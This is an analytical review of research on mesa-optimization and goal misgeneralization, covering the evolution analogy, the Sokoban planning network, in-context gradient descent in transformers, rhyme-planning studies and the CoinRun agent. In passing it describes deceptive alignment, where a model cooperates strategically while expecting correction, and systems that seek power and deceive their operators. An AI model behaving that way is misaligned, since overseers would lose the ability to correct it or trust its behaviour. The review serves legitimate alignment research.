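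"Risks from Learned Optimization" concedes in a footnote that its analogy with human evolution wouldn't survive intense scrutiny, and offers it as an illustration and, "to some extent, an existence proof". An existence proof supports the claim that selection *can* produce a planner whose goals differ from what it was selected for. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether gradient descent would do the same. It is also unclear whether humans meet the paper's definition of an optimizer, since nobody has shown that the brain stores a single objective and searches for ways to satisfy it.

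The word "optimizer" accurately describes evolution, the misaligned optimizers it produced, and gradient descent. But a retelling that infers from evolution's result that gradient descent will also produce misaligned optimizers needs a further premise, that the two processes are alike in whatever caused that result. The paper gives a reason to doubt this premise. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, so the brain's design has to fit through what the paper calls an information funnel. This favours compact designs, and compactness was supposed to favour search. Gradient descent sets each parameter directly and has no such funnel. Early humans also couldn't learn about DNA from their senses, so evolution could have aligned them with genetic fitness only by building in a model of it. A language model's training data, by contrast, can include descriptions of what its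 developers want.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds a difference in timing. He was arguing against the prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead of alignment, as human capabilities leapt ahead of what evolution had selected for. The animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps before selection slightly shifts the balance of traits, and what they have learned is lost when they die. Gradient descent has no such loss, because each update starts from the parameters that the last one left. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay, similarly argues that natural selection produced an inner optimizer because of properties that deep learning lacks. Networks may still search, but the case for thinking they do has to come from facts about networks.

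### Mesa-control, a repair that drops search

One way to repair the argument is to stop requiring search. Demski calls a trained system that plans or otherwise optimizes internally a mesa-searcher. His mesa-controllers include all of these and also any simpler system that effectively steers towards an objective, for instance by acting like a thermostat or by having memorized interventions that work. He points out that there is no obvious place to draw a line between search and memory:

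- brute-force search through a large space of strategies
- search guided by heuristics
- methods such as Newton's, which use a problem's structure but still proceed in repeated steps
- methods such as calculus, which find a solution directly
- decision trees
- lookup tables

Demski argues that if a mesa-controller and a mesa-searcher are equally effective, they are equally worrying, because the consequences are the same. If controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they are just an easier case of the same problem.

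The researcher Richard Ngo objected that "mesa-controller" seems to cover every highly competent policy. Demski accepted this and narrowed the term to exclude completely myopic systems. A system that answers each question and gives no weight to what happens afterwards doesn't steer the world in any direction, even if its answers are bad. He wasn't sure how to define "completely myopic", though.

The repair makes the first half of the argument easy to defend, since training clearly produces competent policies, but it makes the second half harder. A searcher has an objective by definition, but a merely competent policy doesn't, so we need a reason to expect it to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Demski raises this difficulty, asking why a network would memorize good strategies for an objective it was never trained on. He answers that realistic strategies compress what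 worked in training into simpler patterns, rather than storing it in a lookup table, and that a simple pattern can generalize wrongly to new cases.

That explains individual mistakes better than it explains a consistent hidden aim. Demski concedes that a system with no explicitly represented objective has little reason to be *systematically* misaligned. If it picks up several bad habits, nothing makes them serve the same end. He therefore suggests that the most useful definition of an inner optimizer might be a system that explicitly represents an objective, with or without search. That definition would again depend on a represented goal, which researchers would have to find.

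### Whether gradient descent favours search

Vendrov disputed the step about compactness. The usual measure of a program's simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the same job, however long it takes to run. Search does very well by this measure. For example, a program can sort a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order, which takes very little code but far too much time unless the list is short. Human programmers also like short code, and Vendrov suspects that this is why search seems natural to them.

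The problem is different in deep learning because computation and memory are fixed in advance at, say, 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training looks for the parameters that perform best within these limits. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for better rules of thumb. Vendrov concluded that search is much less likely than people believed, with exceptions such as random mazes, which have so few regularities to exploit that a network might well learn to search them. His argument doesn't address control, including control that relies on a represented target.

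One commenter defended the link between training and short descriptions. He argued that behaviours with short descriptions correspond to larger regions of parameter space, so gradient descent, which starts at a random point, is more likely to end up in one of them. Vendrov asked what the short description of GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, was supposed to be. He thinks that gradient descent is biased towards functions that are small by a certain mathematical measure, which is different from having a short description. The exchange didn't settle whether training favours short descriptions, and the step about compactness depends on the answer.

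Vendrov's argument with Wentworth went differently because they meant different things by "search". Vendrov meant a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best. Wentworth meant a general method that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. In his view, listing possible actions and checking their consequences is the crudest way to do this, and skilled people spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies. Vendrov replied that someone who weighs a few dozen possibilities isn't doing much search. He added that Wentworth's definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard procedure for solving linear equations that considers no candidates.

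Wentworth's broad sense of "search" makes it easier to believe that training produces search, because a method that works on many problems is useful and need not be slow. But such a method takes the objective as an input. A network could use one to pursue whatever the user's instructions call for, or a different subgoal every few seconds, without having a lasting objective of its own. It is equivocation to use the broad sense to show that training favours search and then conclude that the network has a fixed mesa-objective. That conclusion also requires a reason to think that something in the network keeps supplying the same objective.

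*Clarifying mesa-optimization* tries to replace the yes-or-no question with one of degree. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. She probably relies on heuristics instead of searching through a tree of moves, but those heuristics come from years of play, including many hours of slower search. The essay expects networks to be similar, with a messy stack of heuristics that approximates search in places. It argues that a network that processes its input once, through a fixed number of layers, can repeat a step only a limited number of times, and that storing copies of the same procedure in many layers looks wasteful. It also notes that the network in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, still plays very well with its tree search turned off. Such a network is trained to imitate the results of a search, as Vendrov noted of AlphaZero, a closely related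 program, which makes it rather like the grandmaster.

The comparison is good, but the essay draws two conflicting conclusions from it. One is that the hurried grandmaster is not optimizing, and that networks work in roughly the same way. The other is that current networks already do mesa-optimization, just not very well. The second is true only if "mesa-optimization" includes heuristics that approximate search, which a network can use without containing any objective. In the 2019 sense, the grandmaster's instincts are a product of optimization, like the bottle cap.

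The essay makes predictions that could turn out wrong. It predicts that a network trained on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, will not rediscover the standard algorithms. It also predicts that a general language model will use different internal circuits for Go and for chess, even though one search procedure would serve for both. The essay limits its claims to a single pass through the network. Today's leading models run the network many times to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the argument about fixed depth doesn't apply to the whole process. Such a model can write out several plans and compare them, which counts as search under any common definition, though the objective is often one that the user has just typed in.

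### A theorem about world models

The strongest candidate for a bridging premise is the proof in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof starts from behaviour and ends with a claim about what the agent has learned, so it seems to be exactly the premise the argument is missing.

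The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes.
- The agent sees the whole state, and its policy is deterministic. The policy takes a goal as well as the history so far, and returns an action.
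- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest one.
- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

Anyone who can question such an agent can then calculate an estimate $\hat p$ of each probability $p$. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is limited by

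$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)\,(n-1)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. We give the agent a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways. Both require pulling the lever 100 times, but in one the door must open at most $r$ times, and in the other it must open more than $r$ times. The agent has to commit to one with its first action. A perfect agent commits to whichever is more likely, so as we raise $r$ from 0, it switches at the typical number of openings. If it switches at around 30, the door opens about 30 percent of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on $\delta$.

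The theorem requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the next step even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities. Their method sometimes works when the theorem's assumptions fail. Every agent they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models still had a low average error as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the whole state. It also shows that the theorem needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences.

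Much depends on the assumption of competence, though. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent isn't competent at the relevant goals in the real environment, one can construct a false model of the environment under which the same policy looks competent. A researcher who sees only the policy might then recover a model that makes sense of the agent's behaviour but is wrong about the world. Researchers therefore need to check the agent's competence independently before drawing conclusions from its choices.

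Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't establish search. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it shows the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorem holds for any architecture, so it would apply to an enormous table that listed a good action for every history and every goal in the proof. The same questions would recover the same probabilities from the table, even though it compares no plans. "Contains a world model" therefore has two senses, much like "optimizer". It can mean that an observer could work out the model from the agent's choices, or that the agent has a model inside it and consults it. One might reasonably reply that no real network is large enough to be such a table, so it must compute its actions more compactly, but whether that computation is search is still disputed.

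The theorem is even less informative about an agent's objective, because the goal is one of its inputs. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model, and Richens and colleagues infer a model from a policy and a goal. Their agent also does nearly as well as possible at every goal it is given, up to a certain depth, so it behaves like an obedient tool. A mesa-optimizer with a conflicting objective could pass for such an agent if it cooperated strategically while it expected correction, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it gives no reason to expect it.

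The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanged environment, whereas the 2019 argument concerns a changed environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Their result counts against the idea that a network could handle long and varied tasks by reflex, without having learned how its environment works. A system that has learned this has the knowledge it would need to plan. Researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it plans, and what it plans for.

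## Reports of optimizers found inside trained networks

Since 2023, two research groups have reported finding mesa-optimizers inside trained networks. One network estimates the rule behind a sequence of numbers, and the other pushes boxes around a board. Studies of language models use the related words "optimizer" and "planning" for things different from either.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

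*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on synthetic sequences. In the simplest version, each item $s_t$ is a list of numbers, and a hidden linear rule turns each item into the next. The rule differs between sequences, so the network can't memorize it and has to estimate it from the items received so far, while its parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

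Their hypothesis was that the network builds a small linear model, $\Phi$, of the current sequence and improves it by gradient descent on an inner loss:

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

This loss measures how badly $\Phi$ would have predicted the items so far. Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4, and the hidden rule is doubling. If $\Phi$ starts at 0, it predicts 0 every time, and the loss is $\tfrac12\cdot2^2+\tfrac12\cdot4^2=10$. The slope of the loss there is $-(2\times1+4\times2)=-10$. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step moves $\Phi$ from 0 to 1, and the loss falls to 2.5. The prediction for the next item is then $1\times4=4$. The right answer is 8, and a second step would bring the prediction to 6.

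Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified attention layer can perform one such step exactly. An attention layer adds up information from earlier positions, weighted by how well each one matches the current position. In the example, the layer would multiply each earlier item by the current item, weight the item that came next by the result, add up the weighted items, and multiply the sum by 0.1: $0.1\times(2\times(1\times4)+4\times(2\times4))=4$. This is the same prediction, although $\Phi=1$ never appears in the calculation.

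The evidence that trained networks run optimization algorithms internally is strongest for the simplest networks. After training, the parameters of a one-layer network closely matched the pattern in the proof, and its error equalled that of one well-tuned gradient step. The evidence is less direct for standard transformers. As the sequence gets longer, the error of a network with seven attention layers falls in almost the same way as the error of seven steps of a related algorithm. Different algorithms can have similar error curves, but a coincidence is less likely here because the researchers tuned the algorithm for its own performance, not to resemble the transformer.

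In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied when training produces a transformer that performs gradient descent in context. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer, started from a convenient pattern of parameters, learns to perform exactly one gradient step if the data meet a certain condition. The condition holds, for example, if the numbers in a sequence's first item are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. Without it, the trained network generally does not perform ordinary gradient descent on this loss. Even when the condition holds, the single step can predict poorly. For example, the learned procedure fails to recover the true sequence when the first item is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Whether transformers "learn by gradient descent in context" therefore depends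 partly on the data, and the claim can't be assumed to hold for ordinary text.

### Whether this meets the 2019 definition

Von Oswald and colleagues say that they chose the word "mesa-optimizer" to emphasize that the mechanism comes from training and isn't built into the network. The 2019 definition also required an internal search and an explicitly represented objective, and people who discussed this line of research online disagreed about whether the mechanism qualified.

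One side argued that a trained network counts as an optimizer if it runs gradient descent on squared error, because gradient descent is an optimization algorithm and squared error is an objective. They objected to reserving "optimizer" for systems that seek power, because that would exclude the training process itself.

A critic replied that a program that can take the derivative of any function differs from one that computes a single fixed function, which happens to be the derivative of something. These transformers are of the second kind. Nobody could redirect them to minimize, say, the absolute error instead of the squared error, because the squared error isn't stored as a separate part. The critic said that if such a program counts as an optimizer, then so does every program, since we can always invent a function that is highest when the program does what it does.

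The first side accepted that being able to change the target matters, but said it isn't obvious how much of a circuit someone can replace before it stops being the same optimizer with a new target. For example, a circuit might switch between three kinds of error depending on the prompt, or switching might require a change to one internal parameter.

The critic has the stronger argument about the one-layer network. As the arithmetic above shows, that network computes a weighted sum, with no candidates and no stored objective. The deeper networks are closer to search in the broad sense, because each layer improves on the previous layer's estimate.

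Another commenter thought the question was beside the point, since most functions are safe to optimize. This matters more than the dispute over the definition. The inner loss is computed on items that have already arrived, which the network cannot change. The network only updates its estimate of the rule. Even if someone fed each prediction back in as the next item, the procedure would not pick predictions to make later ones easier. In Skalse's terms, it solves an optimization problem without optimizing its environment.

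The 2023 paper contains a small case of an inner loss that no longer fits its task. The researchers gave the trained transformers a different kind of problem, a list of questions and answers in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$. The first layer had learned to pair every item with its neighbour, so it correctly paired $x_1$ with $y_1$ but also paired $y_1$ with $x_2$, which are unrelated. The networks still learned from the examples, but less well than they could have, and at first their error rose. This resembles pseudo-alignment, since the inner loss suited the training data and not the new data, although here it only led to worse predictions.

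### A network that plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, to play the game. They did not program it to search, but it solved more levels when they gave it time to compute before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

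FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, trained its own copy of the network. Its blog post *Pacing outside the box* presented the network as the clear-cut example of a mesa-optimizer that researchers had lacked, though it added that the network might not behave as a utility maximizer. The group's paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), was more cautious. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. The researchers found that the network had a plan. A simple decoder could read from the network's state where it would push the boxes, with over 90 percent accuracy up to 50 moves ahead, and editing that state changed the moves. But they couldn't find any representation of how good each plan was, and they concluded, with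 low confidence, that the network did not search.

A mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense has to search, so a network that has a plan but doesn't search is not one. The blog post's label would be correct only if "mesa-optimizer" meant a network that plans.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. The network's state has 96 channels, each of which is a map of the board with one number per square. They classify 59 of these as path channels. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel, for instance, means that the network will push a box right from that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover later ones. The network builds its plans in these channels as follows:

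1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to each box and, working backwards, next to each target.
2. Small grids of weights, the plan extension kernels, lengthen the paths by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a path more strongly in a straight line than around a corner.
3. If a path runs into a wall, the wall square gets a negative number. The same kernels carry it back along the path, which erases the last part and lets an alternative grow.
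4. When two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. The paper calls this winner-takes-all.

The researchers tested the last two steps by interfering with them. When they forced the numbers at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. When they removed the weights that let "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

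They also erased the information the channels carried over from the previous move, but still let them respond to the current picture of the board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

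In another test, the researchers edited channels to make the network choose a different move. This unsurprisingly worked 99.7 percent of the time for the channels that pass the next move to the output, compared with 86.3 percent for those that represent the paths of boxes and 53.2 percent for those that represent the player's own path. The last figure is low partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. These scores measure only effects on the next move, so the memory test is better evidence that the network relies on longer plans.

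### What the Sokoban network optimizes for

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their work settles "whether or not agentic mesa-optimizers exist", and that such mesa-optimizers do exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes their Sokoban network from transformers that fit a linear model. The Sokoban network steers an environment, although only a simulated one.

There is now good evidence that the network performs search. It holds several partial paths at once, drops those that fail and selects among the rest. The 2024 study had looked for this and not found it. The network's objective is harder to identify.

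The 2025 paper proposes that the strength of the numbers in the path channels works like a value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network chooses the strongest path. If so, the value differs from the training reward, which includes a penalty of 0.1 for every move. A network that estimated this reward would rate a long path below a short one, but the numbers in the path channels don't record a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter path anyway, because paths grow one square at a time and the shorter one is finished first.

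To confirm this, the researchers used a level with one route of length 13 and another of length 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving two squares missing from each. The network took the longer route, because the kernels completed it in a straight line and so more strongly. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network took the short one. It therefore selects whichever path connects first and uses strength to break ties, which in normal play looks like a preference for short paths.

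This is a real example of an inner criterion that differs from the reward but produces nearly the same behaviour in training. The paper calls the difference benign. The experiment revealed it only because the researchers edited the network's memory.

Whether the objective is "explicitly represented" depends on how strictly we read the phrase. The network represents where the targets are, but it has no separate part that scores finished plans. The number that means "push right here" also serves as the score, and the preference for short paths exists only in the timing. The network therefore fails the 2019 definition on a strict reading, but meets it on the looser reading that Hubinger gave on AXRP, where the objective is whatever the parts jointly work towards. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which describes the start of this line of research, makes a more modest claim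 about a similar network. It calls that network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says it can optimize for only a very limited range of goals.

Solving a level also takes more than finding paths for boxes. The largest reward, 10 points, is for getting all four boxes onto targets, and the order in which the player moves them can decide whether that is possible. The 2025 paper can't explain how the network chooses which box to work on or when it switches, and 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning. The network may well represent the goal of finishing the level in some way, since with extra time to compute, it stops pushing the first box too early on levels where that would block the rest. But researchers have located only an objective for moving a single box to a target.

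### "Hot mess" and the behaviour of language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable language models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because their mistakes are inconsistent. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the part that its typical answer gets wrong, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. They then defined

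$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini were tested on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

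This measure applies to optimizers defined by their behaviour, and it describes only their mistakes. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, so its error-incoherence is 2/(8 + 2) = 0.2. A better model with a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.8 has an error-incoherence of 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8. The better model makes a tenth of the error and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is four times as high.

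In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) accused the paper of equivocating between this technical sense of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another apologized for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post, which they revised, but defended the main result. He argued that companies are working hard to reduce their models' total error, but that this doesn't tell us what the remaining errors will look like.

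That defence is fair, but the measure can't show whether a model searches internally. A chess program that breaks ties at random might lose in a different way every time, which would count as incoherent even though the program searches. A lookup table with one wrong entry does no search, but it scores as perfectly coherent because it makes the same mistake every time.

The link between reasoning length and incoherence can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that questions that take longer are usually harder, so they compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. But a model might reason for longer because it is already unsure, in which case the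 length doesn't cause the incoherence.

The paper also says that language models, before reinforcement learning, are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". The blog post, as RobertM quotes it, left out the part about reinforcement learning. The contrast is misleading in either version, because a dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. A computer running gradient descent is one, and so is every optimizing system in Flint's sense. The paper makes a more careful point, that very few of all possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed loss. A co-author agreed in the comments that nearly every interesting property is also rare among them. Training doesn't choose systems at random, so this rarity alone is little evidence about what training produces.

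The paper does mention mesa-optimizers in connection with one experiment. The researchers trained transformers to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which the paper interprets as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. But each correct step depended only on the current position, so a network could learn to compute it directly, without comparing options or representing a lowest point. The experiment tests how well networks imitate an optimizer's behaviour but doesn't show whether they contain one.

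### Language models that plan a rhyme

Other researchers have looked for planning inside language models. In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The team found that the model represented "rabbit" ahead of time, and that changing this representation changed both the final word and the words before it.

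Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this result into a definition of planning with two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular later word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the later one fit. They required evidence from changing the representation, because a future word can be decoded even when the model isn't planning. For example, a decoder could predict the future output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

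One study tested the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80 percent of the time, and the smallest models always chose "a". Models that succeeded had internal features for "accountant" that were active before they wrote the article. Switching the features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them made failing models better at it.

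In tests on rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the models' features for one rhyme with those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which shows forward planning. The words in the middle of the line suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had, so there was no clear backward planning. They also report that planning several words ahead was rare even in the largest model.

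Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that decoding can mislead, because a model may not use the information a decoder finds in it. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a simple decoder could predict the rhyme from the model's state at the line break, before the second line began. When they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models continued to attend to the last word of the first line instead of using the rhyme information at the line break.

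According to Ma and Rui, *What's the plan?* (2026), another study that intervened on models' internal states, also found that most open models of up to about 30 billion parameters rely on that last word. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that when two models generated random samples, signs of future output in their internal states weakened sharply the further ahead that output was.

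These studies test for a represented goal, where "goal" means a word or rhyme that the model is working towards. None of them shows a model comparing several possible rhymes and choosing the best. By the definitions in the 2024 Sokoban study, they are evidence of plans but not of search. The goal also lasts only from the first line of the poem, which supplies it, until the model writes the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen, and Ma and Rui, found stronger signs in larger models, so the weak results provide little evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

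In theory, a network can carry out a search within a single pass. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with $k$ layers that searches a graph, a set of connected points, by looking $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead. That is 9 steps with 6 layers and 129 with 10. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can find this solution, given suitably chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning. This weakens the argument in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that a fixed number of layers leaves little room for repeated steps, because each extra layer nearly doubles how far ahead this transformer can search. However, a model trained on ordinary text might never develop anything similar.

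### What the findings lend to the 2019 argument

The Sokoban network supports the claim that training can produce search better than the analogy with evolution does, because gradient descent produced the network. It also eases a worry raised by Hubinger and colleagues that half-built search might be useless and so never develop, since the winner-takes-all mechanism appeared within the first 1 percent of training. But the task and the design both favour search. Sokoban levels resemble the random mazes that Vendrov allowed as an exception to his argument, and a recurrent network can reuse the same weights for every step of a search, which a transformer can't do in a single pass. Extending the result to language models requires a further assumption about what those models learn. The network's departure from its reward supports the claim that an inner criterion can differ from the training objective,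 but not the claim that the difference will be harmful.

The transformers that fit a linear model support the narrower claim that training can install a procedure that nobody specified and that improves the network's answers as it runs. Someone who cites them as proof that dangerous mesa-optimizers exist is using "optimizer" in two senses, because the argument about danger requires a system that chooses actions by their consequences. The rhyme studies come closer to showing goals in one respect, since the target they found causes the model's later choices. A target that persisted across tasks and conflicted with the user's request would be stronger evidence for the 2019 argument.

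*The Hot Mess of AI* addresses the final step, in which a network competently pursues the wrong objective. Its results are evidence against consistent pursuit on long tasks of the kind it tested. But those tasks had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. They worry that if objectives are badly specified, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. Their experiments also didn't test what happens when two objectives that agreed throughout training diverge, which is the situation the 2019 argument is about.

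## The CoinRun agent and the argument that counts possible goals

Researchers had already put much simpler agents in that situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents in game levels where two objectives always agreed, then changed the levels so that they no longer did. Their main example uses CoinRun, a platform game for measuring how well trained agents handle new levels. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the player starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond fixed and moving obstacles. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward.

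Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but scores badly because it appears to pursue something other than the reward. The reward was for the coin all along, so the developers had not chosen the wrong one.

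An agent that only ran right would still hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A script that only chose among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50 percent. They think the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill with obstacles, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that couldn't see the coin, and found that their agent missed the coin less often. The coin may therefore have attracted their agent slightly.

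Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did far better with moved coins when they put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. But in a maze game where a mouse has to find cheese, the agent kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until training had spread the cheese over quite a large region.

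### Descriptions that fit the CoinRun agent

Several descriptions fit what the agent did in training, and each predicts something different in a suitably altered level.

| Description | Altered level | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin | The coin lies halfway along | It collects the coin |
| Wants to reach the end wall | The agent can pass through the wall | It stops at the wall or comes back to it |
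| Wants to get as far right as possible | The only way right starts with a long detour to the left | It takes the detour |
| Moves right whenever it can | The same detour | It gets stuck |
| Avoids walls and hazards | There are no hazards | It has no reason to go anywhere |

The moved coin counts against the first description. Langosco and colleagues also tried a wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept going right all 114 times that it reached the wall. An agent that avoided walls would hardly jump against one indefinitely. Avoiding hazards does seem to affect behavior, though, because Armstrong and colleagues show a level where their agent stayed on the left instead of passing some monsters. The detour would distinguish between the two remaining descriptions. To take it, the agent would have to move away from the place it was heading for, and an agent with a simple habit of moving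 right would never do that. Success would suggest planning only if the training levels had contained no similar detours.

Reinforcement learning of this kind trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses the estimates to adjust the policy, but the critic doesn't choose actions. Langosco and colleagues found that its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In the wall experiment, when the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went straight on. Someone who looked for the agent's goal in the critic's estimates would have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall, and would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

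"Move right" is an attributed goal. It predicts the agent's behaviour better than the alternatives, and Langosco and colleagues offer it as a behavioural objective in roughly the 2019 sense. They say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their network has no memory and chooses each action from a single image of the game, so a rule like "go right and jump at obstacles" could produce everything they saw without the network representing a destination.

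The paper's introduction goes further and warns that systems which competently pursue a misaligned goal may seek power and deceive their operators. To do this for the sake of its goal, a system must work out what would help achieve it, and nothing in CoinRun shows an agent doing so. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that its agent did not reason this way. The agent got rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half were useless. An agent that reasoned from chests back to keys would have stopped earlier. These results support the warning only if one also assumes that more capable systems will plan for whatever objective their behaviour suggests.

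### The cheese channels in a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverge, it reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps, so the network seems more likely to go to cheese that is nearby in a straight line, even if the path is long.

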